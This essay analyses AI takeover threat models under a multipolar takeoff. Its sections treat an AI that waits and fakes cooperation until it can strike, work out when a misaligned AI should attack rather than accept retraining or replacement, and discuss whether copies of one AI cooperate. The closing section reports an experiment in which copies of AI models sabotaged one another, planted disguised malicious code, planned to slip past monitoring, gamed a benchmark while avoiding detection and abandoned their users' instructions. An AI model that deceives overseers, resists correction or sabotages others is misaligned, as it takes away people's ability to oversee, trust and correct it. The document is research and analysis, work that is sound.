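# Multipolar AI takeoff: how rivals and copies change the first AI's strategy

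## What is a multipolar takeoff, and how would a lone AI behave?

A multipolar AI takeoff is a hypothetical period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it while several independent AI systems hold power and none can dictate to the rest. In a unipolar takeoff, by contrast, one system pulls so far ahead that nothing can stop it. Much of the early work on AI takeover was based on the unipolar case, with a single AI choosing when to act against humanity. But if AI improves slowly enough, the first system able to attempt a takeover may have to contend with other AIs as well as people, and some of those AIs may be copies or altered versions of itself.

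### Takeoff, polarity and the singleton

Most of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, especially his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom defines takeoff as the transition from human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence. He calls it fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries, as the researcher Katja Grace explains in *Superintelligence 6*, her reading guide to the book. Later writers use a shorter scale, and by "slow" they usually mean years rather than days or weeks.

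Bostrom's model of the speed is a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of turning that effort into gains. Past what Bostrom calls crossover, the AI itself supplies most of the effort, so optimization power grows with the AI's own ability. He concluded from this that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, but did not rule out a slow one. Grace doubts the argument. In her reconstruction, the most controversial step is the claim that a high ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance before crossover must either produce explosive growth by itself or mean that crossover is close. Even a slow takeoff, spread over five years, could end with machines far more capable than any human.

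The terms "unipolar" and "multipolar" come from international relations, where, according to a wiki entry on the EA Forum (2021), they describe how many centres of power the world has. Strictly, a world with two centres is bipolar and one with three or more is multipolar, but people sometimes use "multipolar" for anything that is not unipolar, and writers on AI mostly do the same. In *Superintelligence 17*, Grace's guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, a multipolar scenario is one where no single agent takes over the world. People could still lose all their power in such a scenario. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), gives the example of chimpanzees, which have no say in how the world is run even though no single human rules it.

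Bostrom's term for the unipolar end state, "singleton", predates his book. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". It can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, but so could a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic, and a singleton could contain many agents who each pursue their own ends. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, including arms races. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form one.

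One way to form a singleton is to gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it to keep everyone else from catching up. Such an advantage is a lead large enough to overcome all opposition, or, in Bostrom's words as *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes them, advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Readers discussing Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) used historical examples to consider how large the lead would have to be. One proposed the United States in its first year with the atomic bomb. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would hardly have crippled it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a project with a billion-dollar budget and noted that even a thousandfold rise in its productivity would leave it smaller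 than the world's militaries. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast change, especially if it surprised everyone, could give a project a decisive advantage. Without such change, he saw little reason to think AI exceptional.

It can be hard to say how many agents a world contains. Bostrom allows that a singleton could form by convergence, if all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values. A million separate AIs that agreed on everything that mattered would then count as one agency. *Paths to singleton*, a framework for comparing takeoff scenarios, similarly assumes that agents with the same utility function (the same ranking of outcomes) will coordinate so well that they can be treated as a single agent. But it is unclear how similar agents must be to count as one. Diplomats, for example, treat the United States as one actor even though it has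 some 330 million people. Some writers therefore prefer a narrower definition, which calls a world multipolar only if conflict between its agents is a real possibility. The wider definition requires only that the agents' values differ in some nontrivial way.

The same forecast can count as multipolar under the wider definition and unipolar under the narrower one. An example is a future in which AIs with somewhat different values cooperate smoothly. The wider definition seems better for studying rivalry because it leaves open the question being studied, which is whether the agents would fight.

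### What "shared source code" means for a neural network

Older writing about AIs that share source code assumes an ordinary program, written by a programmer and readable by another program. Today's models also run on such code, but it is fairly short and explains little about how any one of them behaves. The weights now fill the role that source code has in the older arguments. They are the many numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output.

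A developer can run the same weights as many times as the available machines allow. Each running process is a copy, or instance. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) treats the possibility of many copies as the main difference between a language model's situation and a person's, because a self that consists of weights, or of a goal, can exist in several instances at once, and one can end while others continue. Two copies start with identical weights but begin to differ immediately, because they receive different instructions, build up different memories and have different tools and permissions. One copy may be bargaining for a buyer while another bargains for the seller.

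*Where is the Mind?* (2026) offers a human analogy in which captors run several instances of a man named Chanda in parallel to get more code out of him. Every instance has his skills, temperament and values, and none is aware of the others. Most people would say that each of them is Chanda. Yet the paper acknowledges that simultaneous instances lack psychological connections with one another and can hold contradictory beliefs. This matters a good deal for strategy, because two copies that would agree about everything if they pooled what they know may still work against each other when they can't.

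Other systems share ancestry but don't have exactly the same weights. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on narrower material, changes some or all of the weights and produces a variant. A developer may also replace a model with a new version whose goals may differ. "The same AI" therefore has no single meaning. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports six coherent framings of an AI self: the weights, the instance, the collective, the lineage, the character, and the system together with the software scaffolding around it. An AI would lose everything when its process ended if it identified with its instance, but little if it identified with its weights. Whether copies in fact have the same goals is a separate and largely empirical question.

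### Why a lone AI would wait

The term "first mover" is best reserved for the first AI *able* to attempt a takeover, even if another AI attempts one sooner. The first able AI may wait for years, or never try, while a weaker system that came later makes an attempt because it expects its developer to replace it.

In *The polarity problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the first suitably powerful AI knows it is first, and infer that it will plan and carry out an attack on all potential rivals as soon as it can. The inference is much weaker if the AI doesn't know it is first. In their model, an AI reaches the threshold for being able to attack once it is pursuing its goals autonomously and can plan and execute an attack or a defence, which could happen well before superintelligence.

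The simplest case is an AI that has no rivals, has goals that conflict with human wishes, and would gain by seizing control. Bostrom calls its strategy the treacherous turn. "While weak, an AI behaves cooperatively", he writes in a passage of *Superintelligence* reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. Once it is strong enough to win, it strikes without warning or provocation. Good behaviour while it is weak is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave later, and an AI that grows more agreeable as it grows more capable may only be getting better at seeing how agreeableness helps it.

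The LessWrong entry *Treacherous Turn* describes two capability thresholds behind the turn. An AI does better by trading with others until it is capable enough to take what it wants by force. It also has reason to look friendly until it can resist its operators' attempts to shut it down or change its goals. An AI need not cross both thresholds at once, and it might well learn to evade shutdown long before it could overpower anyone. Until it can evade shutdown, revealing a conflict with human intentions would be self-defeating because, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), this would trigger its own modification or shutdown.

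The same reasoning applies inside training, where the danger to the AI is that its developer changes what it wants. Carlsmith lays out what he calls the classic goal-guarding story in *The goal guarding hypothesis*, a part of his longer report on AIs that fake good behaviour:

1. The AI has a goal that reaches beyond the present training episode (the stretch of time over whose results training directly rewards it), so it wants agents with that goal to survive and hold power in future.
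2. If it performs well in training, the goals that come out at the other end will be ones it would want promoted. If it performs badly, training is more likely to push its goals elsewhere.
3. Having survived training, it, or whatever carries its goals, can expect enough power later to make the wait worthwhile.

An illustrative calculation shows how strong the incentive to wait can be. Suppose a takeover attempt would succeed with probability 0.05 today and 0.6 in a year. Let *h* be the chance that people discover, shut down or retrain the AI in the meantime. Waiting is better if (1 − *h*) × 0.6 is greater than 0.05, which is true for any *h* below about 0.92. If *h* is 0.2, an AI that waits succeeds with probability 0.48, nearly ten times its chance today. This calculation assumes that the AI gets only one try, doesn't care when it wins, and places no value on anything short of takeover.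 An AI that got much of what it wanted by cooperating might never attempt a takeover. But for a lone AI that is still growing, *h* is the only disadvantage of waiting.

Even *h* may overstate the AI's loss. Bostrom notes that an AI could be indifferent to its own end if it expected its programmers to build a successor with a similar utility function. It might even malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine the wreck trust the next system more. The danger of replacement for such an AI is a change of goal, so it loses little or nothing if its successor keeps the goal.

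### The assumptions, and who disputes them

This reasoning assumes a particular kind of hypothetical agent. Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* describes some of the requirements. The agent must choose its actions by searching over plans, the search must include takeover as an option, and the agent must be coherent enough to carry out later what it decides now. People often lack that coherence, for example when they resolve to go to the gym every day and then don't. A strategy of waiting depends heavily on it, because an AI whose priorities drift from month to month can't stick to a long-term plan.

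It also needs long-term goals. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith considers whether training would produce them but does not settle the question. Goals do not seem to come with time limits, so a model that has five minutes to solve a math problem may learn to care about solving it and still care when the time is up. But training does not directly reward concern for what happens after the time limit, and penalizes it whenever it reduces performance. A model that spent its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century would score badly.

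The supposed gain from power has drawn the most criticism. The usual argument for it is instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different agents will tend to seek power because it helps with almost any final goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that one must also show that AIs would pursue power, and pursue it so far as to disempower humanity permanently. He notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. He adds that the standard examples of training gone wrong mostly involve very simple systems, such as an agent that learned to hoard keys instead of opening chests. Language models understand human morality much better than that. He asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research if it were told to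 cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused and gave sensible reasons.

The point about degree is good, and defenders of the baseline do need to argue for it. The exchange with GPT-4o is weaker evidence, because an AI hiding its aims would give the same reply.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position. He models an agent that maximizes expected utility and whose final goals are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. He finds that power is a convergent goal in the sense that such an agent would probably pursue it. But in many situations no measure of power ranks all of the agent's options, and the result then can't be used to predict its choice without some knowledge of its goals. The prediction is firmer for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

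A lone AI close to a decisive strategic advantage is such an agent. An AI among rivals may not be, if the most it can hope for is a share, so the case for expecting it to seek power by default may be weaker. Suppose it seeks power anyway. The calculation that favoured patience assumed that only the AI's own strength and the vigilance of the people around it would change. If other AIs are growing too, a year's delay makes the waiting AI stronger but may strengthen its rivals even more. Is it then still better to wait, and does it matter if some of those rivals run on the same weights?

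## How could a slow takeoff produce many rival AIs, including copies?

The first AI able to attempt a takeover could face several kinds of rivals. Other developers may train models almost as strong. Its own developer will run many copies of it, adapt some of them to particular jobs and eventually replace it. Outsiders may also run its weights, or an imitation of it, if the developer publishes the weights or fails to guard them. All of this could happen during a takeoff of several years, but most of it could not happen in a few days.

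### Several developers close together

The leading developers are close together in late 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into an Intelligence Index. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists the top model, from Anthropic, at 65 points, against a median of 40 for comparable models. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in mid-November with 62 points and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60.

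Which model is ahead depends partly on the test. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version of the index in October, six models from five developers each came first on at least one of the nine tests. One was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, even though it was 12 points behind the leader overall. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra did best on their own set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and cybersecurity. A takeover would presumably require many abilities at once, so a developer that leads on some and trails on others may not have a useful lead.

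Leads are also short. The research group Epoch AI keeps another composite measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped it for about a year after March 2023, but by July 2026 no later model had led for much more than three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports from the same data that the top place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. Developers' leads can last longer than models' leads, because a developer stays ahead when its new model overtakes its old one. The gap between the US and China is wider. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four.

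### Many copies of each model

Each developer can run many copies of a model, because training it takes far more computation than running a copy. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and running takes about two. Active parameters are the weights that a model uses for any one token. The computation used for training is therefore enough to run the finished model on about three times as many tokens as it was trained on.

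Developers of the strongest models rarely disclose how much computation they used for training, so the example here is an open model. The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-235B-A22B in July 2025. It has 22 billion active parameters, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

- Writing one token takes about 2 × 22 billion operations, or 4.4 × 10¹⁰.
- The training computation would therefore pay for 4.8 × 10²⁴ / 4.4 × 10¹⁰ tokens, or about 110 trillion.
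- A copy that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 3.2 billion a year, so 110 trillion tokens would keep about 35,000 copies busy for a year.

If training had lasted three months, the same machines could then run nearly 140,000 copies at once. This is an upper estimate, since chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text than when they train, and long documents require more computation per token. Even at a tenth of the efficiency, the developer could run about 14,000 copies on the day training ended.

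The price to customers is moderate too. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, takes 44 minutes and costs $26.54 for an average task in the Intelligence Index. That is about $36 an hour, or $316,000 a year for a copy that runs nonstop. Cheaper models come close in ability. In October, GPT-6.1 Sol scored within four points of Claude Opus 5.5, then the leader, at about an eighth of the cost per task. Machines and money limit how many copies can run, but an extra copy needs no new training.

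### New versions and fine-tuned variants

Unlike copies, successive versions of a model have different weights, and developers release new versions quickly. Epoch AI lists six models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series between 7 August 2025 and 23 April 2026, about one every seven weeks. At that pace, a single developer would produce about 20 versions in a three-year takeoff. Developers also offer several models at once. The October results from Artificial Analysis included four Anthropic models: Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

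Fine-tuning creates variants of a model that differ less from the original than a new version might. A bank could train a model further on its own records, and a software company could train one on its code. Each would then have a model with somewhat different weights but mostly the same abilities as the original. Researchers disagree about whether the variants' goals would also differ.

### Open, stolen and imitated models

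Customers of a closed model can only send it requests, and its developer can stop serving it. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can run copies, fine-tune them and remove their restrictions, and the developer can't shut those copies down. Epoch AI's list includes several Chinese models that ran on the servers of the hosting firms Fireworks and Together.

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached an open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the strongest open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure, and the strongest American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. Averages for 2026 are similar. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* reports a four-month average, and Mozilla's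 *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

Some tests show a larger gap. Barry puts open models 6 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity, which bears more directly on a takeover than most skills do (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions but only 4 to 6 months on public ones. Models can pick up public questions in training, so the private figure is probably closer to the truth. The same effect may help explain why the best open model's deficit on the Intelligence Index grew from 3 points to 12 in October, when Artificial Analysis moved most of the index to private material.

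Stealing a model could close the gap faster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, judged that AI companies could not stop a well-resourced state from stealing a model's weights. They put the companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five is enough to defeat a state's top-priority operations, and saw no quick way to reach level four. A thief would have an exact copy and could run it out of sight of both the developer and the original AI. A less ambitious method is distillation, in which a competitor sends a model many requests and trains its own model on the answers. The new model imitates the original's behaviour but has different weights, and it's uncertain how far any goals would carry over.

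All of these gaps are between models that the public can use. Developers sometimes hold back their strongest models for safety, business or competitive reasons, so Epoch AI thinks its four-month figure is probably too low. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and selected partners used the model to find and fix bugs before the public had access. Epoch AI reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Neither people nor an AI can therefore reliably tell from public scores who is ahead.

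### Would the rivals be alike?

If most of these AIs had the same goals, a crowded world might contain few real rivals. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that AIs would probably be much alike. He treated this homogeneity as separate from both the speed of takeoff and the number of powers. A takeoff could be slow and involve many organisations, yet consist of AIs that were basically the same. He gave five reasons:

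1. Training will cost so much more than running that whoever trains the first advanced AI can afford many copies. It will be cheaper to copy or fine-tune that AI than to train a new one for each use.
2. Training a competitor will be so expensive that most organisations will buy or license the first AI.
3. The few that do compete, such as a state that doesn't want to depend on another state's AI, will copy the method that worked, because a failed training run would be a costly mistake.
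4. Developers will build later AIs with the help of the first one, or at least with similar techniques. The later AIs should therefore have similar alignment, meaning that they pursue what their makers intend to about the same degree.
5. Less careful developers will eventually be able to match the first AI, but by then the best systems will be far ahead of theirs.

The 2026 figures only partly fit this picture. Copies are as cheap as Hubinger expected, but the cost of training has not limited the field to one developer. At least five have trained a model that leads in some area. A lag of three to six months is also not clearly enough to make latecomers harmless, although in a rapid takeoff it could mean a very large difference in ability.

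Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied that claims about similar AIs should always specify how the AIs are similar. He expected them to share algorithms but not fine-tuning data. Users were already fine-tuning GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, for different tasks. He thought Hubinger had tacitly assumed that AIs with the same algorithms would have the same alignment. Shah also expected them to be about equally aligned, but his reason was that people would work to make them so. He thought that humans, who often fail to cooperate despite their similarities, were more alike than AIs would be. All humans grow up in fairly similar environments, while GPT-3 and the protein-folding program AlphaFold came from completely different ones.

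Hubinger answered that once a model is general enough to do everything its users need, fine-tuning only directs it to the right task. It doesn't change whether the model is really trying to do that task or pursuing something else. The earlier training that made the model general determines this, and every variant shares that training. Shah asked whether this was already true of GPT-3. Hubinger said, with some uncertainty, that he meant systems that had become relatively coherent optimizers, which search for ways to reach an objective of their own. The two had disagreed before about whether models would become such systems.

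Shah also asked why *misaligned* goals should be the same even then. Hubinger pointed out that exact copies share their goals, and he expected fine-tuning to preserve most of them. A deceptive AI that helped build its successor could give it the same goals. Similar training should also tend to produce similar errors, because it favours the same simple substitutes for the intended goal.

Much of this dispute is about when a model's goals become fixed. If that happens during general training, Hubinger is probably right about every AI that descends from one set of weights. If later training can still change the goals, fine-tuned variants may have different goals. Models from different companies share no weights, so the case that their goals will be similar rests mainly on the similarity of their training. As Shah noted, even identical AIs can come into conflict if their goals are indexical,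 meaning that each goal refers to the AI that has it.

Research on large neural networks gives the argument from similar training some support. Suppose someone trains the same kind of network many times, on different samples of data and from different random starting points. The average error on a new example then has three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the distance between the networks' average prediction and the truth. Variance is how widely the individual predictions scatter around that average, so networks with low variance give much the same answers. Statisticians used to expect larger models to have higher variance. Yang and colleagues (2020) found that as neural networks get larger, their variance rises to a peak and then falls. Adlam and Pennington (2020) found that the remaining variance was very small. Valle-Pérez, Mingard and others have found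 signs that networks favour simple functions even before training, which would push separate training runs towards similar solutions.

This is evidence about models' predictions, and only weak evidence about their goals. The networks in these studies learn one task from one kind of data, whereas companies choose their own data and later training. Lin and Dobriban (2021) also found that variance falls with network size only if there are enough training examples relative to the dimension of the data. Two models could answer nearly every test question alike and still act differently if they had a chance to seize power. Separately trained models may well converge in knowledge, but it is still a conjecture that their goals will converge too.

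### Does slow mean multipolar?

Even with so many possible sources of rivals, a slow takeoff might not be multipolar, as Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued in 2019. He accepted for the sake of argument Christiano's forecast of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still put the chance that a single project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

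Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was enough then, he argued, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough when everything moves 10 to 100 times faster, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology. The leader could stay ahead without out-inventing the rest of the world, because it could use everyone's published ideas while keeping its own secret. Secrets would leak, but perhaps not fast enough for rivals to catch up. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb.

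Christiano objected that a project that hoarded its ideas would fall behind. Projects benefit from one another's private innovations by trading, and they need chips, energy and capital from the rest of the economy. Once AI was valuable, a project that sold its products would grow much faster than one that used them only in-house. This objection is weaker against a developer that sells access to a model without revealing how it works, as developers of closed models do today.

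In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo later identified a different mistake in his argument, which was that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. He compares two projects to identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the gap stays at three seconds. If 90% of the acceleration came from a wind that pushed both cars equally, the distance would grow only slightly, and the gap in seconds would shrink a great deal. The wind represents public research, which might supply 90% of a leading project's new ideas.

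Suppose a field produces 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 that nobody else has, which is a lead of three years. If the field speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year and the leader's stock of exclusive ideas stays about the same size, the lead falls to 0.3 years. But under Kokotajlo's rule, the leader needs a lead of three years in a world moving ten times faster, which is now 3,000 ideas. Kokotajlo thinks this tenfold increase would be almost as hard to achieve as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year lead would have been in the twentieth century.

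He still believes that a faster world shortens the lead a project needs, and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are fairly common. He no longer believes that such a lead would easily last. He now thinks that spreading research over many projects makes it much harder for any of them to gain a decisive advantage. If one company did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, he thinks that would probably be enough for such an advantage. He also notes that small groups often gain control of large ones, so a company might capture a government through lobbying without having to fight it.

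Today's public leads are too short by this calculation. The median stay at the top of Epoch AI's index is about 0.13 years, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag is about 0.25 years. Both are below the minimum of 0.3 years, which itself assumes a world changing 100 times faster than during the Industrial Revolution. A secret model could be further ahead. The calculation would also change if a developer's own AIs did most of its research, because less of its progress would then come from advances that help every developer.

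Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether a small lead in capability would be decisive. They imagine AI passing through numbered capability levels, CL-1, CL-2 and so on. Perhaps no single step is decisive, and a country with AI at CL-30 could dominate rivals at CL-15 but not rivals just behind it. People who want their country to win an AI race seem to assume instead that at some level AI will dominate every weaker system, even those one level below. Military power may also depend on having many weapons, such as drones, which take time to build. And countries that fall behind can steal or distil the leader's models, sabotage its data centres or even bomb them.

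If this is right, the speed of takeoff matters because it determines how many levels behind a rival is for a given lag. A rival that is 93 days behind is one level behind if each level takes three months, but 13 levels behind if each takes a week. The lead an AI needs also depends on how quickly it could prepare an attack and how quickly its rivals could prepare a defence.

An intelligence explosion, in which each AI quickly builds a better one, could therefore open a decisive gap even between projects that started close together. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such an explosion would also make people more likely to lose control of their AI, and then no country would hold the advantage. But the escaped AI could hold the decisive advantage itself, so their argument gives governments a good reason not to race but no reason to expect a multipolar outcome.

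## Do copies of one AI work together or compete?

Whether two copies of an AI are allies depends on what each of them wants, and having the same weights does not settle that. Their goals could be related in several ways:

- Both copies may have the same impersonal goal, meaning a goal that makes no reference to whoever holds it. If each wants malaria eradicated, neither has reason to mind which of them does it.
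- Both may have the same indexical goal. If each copy wants to run the hospital itself, the two would state their goal in identical words ("that I run the hospital"), and at most one of them can achieve it.
- People may give the copies different goals. One law firm could have a copy argue a claimant's case while another firm has a second copy argue for the defendant.

If an AI has an indexical goal such as "that I keep running", whether its copies work together or compete depends on what it counts as itself. If it identifies with its own process, it will compete with other copies for the last free server. If it identifies with its weights, all the copies are on the same side, and the threat to them is a new version with different weights. If it identifies with its whole lineage, it might not see the new version as a threat.

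It is uncertain whether training would produce indexical goals. It might, because training scores each copy on what it achieves in its own episode, so a goal such as "that I score well in this episode" fits the training signal closely. Alex Meinke, an AI safety researcher, objects that models first learn from an enormous amount of text, which might favour goals about the real world over goals about the current episode. Hubinger expects some indexical goals because people have them, and an AI that serves its user faithfully will want that user in particular to do well. He still thinks that copies could cooperate fairly effectively on such goals.

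An impersonal goal doesn't guarantee peace either. Two copies may want the same bridge built to the same plan but be unable to check each other's reasoning or confirm that their goals match. Each may worry that the other has bad information or has been tampered with, and decide that it must stay in charge to make sure the bridge is built correctly. Both would then start collecting money and machinery, and they would soon be fighting over the same equipment even though they want the same thing.

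### Would competition favour loyal copies?

Even if some copies were selfish, competition might eliminate them. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) makes this argument about emulations, hypothetical programs that imitate a human brain closely enough to do a person's work. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for their shared aims.

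Much of a superorganism's advantage comes from having copies that don't resist deletion. People do far better work when rested and interested than they do on average. A superorganism could save an emulation at its best moment, start a fresh copy from that state for every short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. A superorganism could also teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, build the next generation from the best performers, and delete the rest. An emulation that cared about its own survival would try to escape either arrangement.

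Deleting copies after a limited time also helps keep them loyal. New copies have the same motives as the saved state they came from, so an owner can learn about all of them by testing some exhaustively. Their motives may then diverge as they gain experience. A copy that goes on learning remembers what it sacrificed but not what the other copies gained, so it could gradually become less generous. Members of a superorganism would agree to be deleted before their values had drifted.

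Shulman expects market competition to favor superorganisms. If emulations earn more than their hardware costs, owners will make more of them until wages fall to the cost of the hardware. Even a modest advantage then determines which emulations can keep running. If an hour of computing costs $1 and an ordinary emulation earns exactly $1 an hour, a superorganism that produces 10% more can bid the price of computing up to $1.10, which its competitors can't afford. A government that forbade this would risk falling behind countries that did not.

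The same indifference to individual loss would matter in war. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other in a first strike, although retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Self-concerned individuals would dread a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could quickly replace the members it lost, so it would see their deaths as no worse than routine deletions. Threats that deter people might therefore fail to deter a superorganism. Shulman also suggests that loyal copies could help enforce a treaty between two superorganisms that distrust each other. The two sides could form joint inspection teams and regularly return the inspectors to a saved state so that they could not use what they had seen to plan an attack.

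Emulations might accept such sacrifices for several reasons. Some might regard a copy's survival as their own, so that deletion would be no worse than forgetting last night. Others might be like a soldier who would die for her country, and would do so many times over if other copies could take up her projects. Shulman adds an argument that applies even to an emulation, A, that cares only about its own future. If A is about to become B and C, and cares about both equally, it will probably get more of what it wants if B and C also care equally about each other, so it has a reason to give them that motivation.

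The productivity argument applies less well to current language models. Every conversation starts from the same saved weights, and the process ends when the work does, whether or not the model would have agreed, so a copy's willingness to be ended adds little until copies can resist. Developers also decide which models survive, and a developer worried about takeover would try to select against loyalty between copies. Shulman's argument therefore applies best to a later stage, when AIs compete with one another under little human control. Even then, it predicts loyalty only within a group. Two superorganisms with different aims would still be rivals, and would be more formidable than two crowds of selfish individuals.

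### When a new version replaces an old one

Copies stay identical only until a developer changes them. The pseudonymous blogger titotal points out that developers may adjust a system's goals when they fix its bugs. Even a small adjustment can turn two versions into enemies. Suppose version Alpha's goal is to make blue paperclips and version Beta's is to make red ones. If Beta takes control of everything, it fills the world with red paperclips and Alpha's goal fails completely.

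titotal argues that Beta will probably win if Alpha does nothing, because Beta has fewer bugs, more training data and first access to new research. Alpha's only advantage is that it came first. It can use the time to sabotage Beta, to take over secretly while pretending to be Beta, or to start an open war. Early test builds are in an even worse position than Alpha, because their developer is almost certain to replace them. The argument assumes that AIs are maximizers that pursue one goal whatever the consequences, which titotal does not necessarily accept.

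In a 2020 exchange with Hubinger, Shah suggested that a misaligned AI facing replacement might attempt something it knew was unlikely to work. Hubinger thought this less likely if AIs were alike, because he expected misaligned goals to carry over from one version to the next, so the old version would have much less to lose from being replaced.

The two arguments disagree about how much of what the old version wants its successor would deliver. Call this fraction *s*, where 1 means everything and 0 means nothing. Suppose the old version would win with probability *p* if it struck now, and its successor would win later with probability *w* if the old version let it. Striking is better only if

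*p* > *w* × *s*

If *p* is 0.05 and *w* is 0.6, the old version should strike only if *s* is below about 0.083, so it would stand aside for a successor that delivered even a tenth of what it wanted. The calculation leaves out the damage a failed attempt might do to the successor's chances, which would be another reason to hold back.

For titotal's paperclip makers, *s* is zero, because an AI that wants blue paperclips gets nothing from a world full of red ones. A correction that looks minor could therefore leave the old version with nothing to gain from its successor. An AI that would be partly satisfied by many different outcomes would have a much higher *s*. Hubinger's argument is also weaker if the developer replaces a model because it has found a problem with the model's goals, since the successor is then meant to have different goals.

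A conflict between versions could still lead copies of the old version to cooperate. If they all wanted blue paperclips, they would have a common enemy in Beta and little reason to fight one another before Beta was defeated.

### Three copies with conflicting tasks

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) provides some evidence about real copies. It reports experiments with several Claude models, including one that gave copies of the same model conflicting tasks. The researchers told three copies, each on its own virtual machine, to rewrite a Python program that ran on a fourth machine, and assigned each copy a different language. At first, none of the copies knew that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

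Copies of every model got into what Anthropic calls a turf war. They quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage them while protecting their own work. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down competing programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another copy's. A copy of Opus 4.6 planned to disguise its program as a rival's so that the rival's monitoring would leave it alone. A copy of Mythos Preview considered locking the others out. It worried that this might harm "real colleagues", but weighed that against an endless conflict that would leave the program unusable.

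Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

- Force: one copy locked the others out, for instance by revoking their access.
- Passivity: all the copies but one refused to take any further part.
- Truce: all three agreed on a resolution, either by standing down or in some other way.
- No settlement: the conflict was still going on when the four hours ended.

With Mythos 5, about 118 of the 120 episodes (98%) ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or, in dozens of cases, were never settled. Episodes with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours.

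The truces often began when the copies worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They then left apologies in notes and change descriptions, removed their malicious code, and asked for a person to step in. One copy of Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly itself. In several episodes, copies of Mythos 5 held a tournament to see which programming language gave the fastest program. The copy assigned to Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught "metric shopping". The losers conceded, abandoning their users' instructions.

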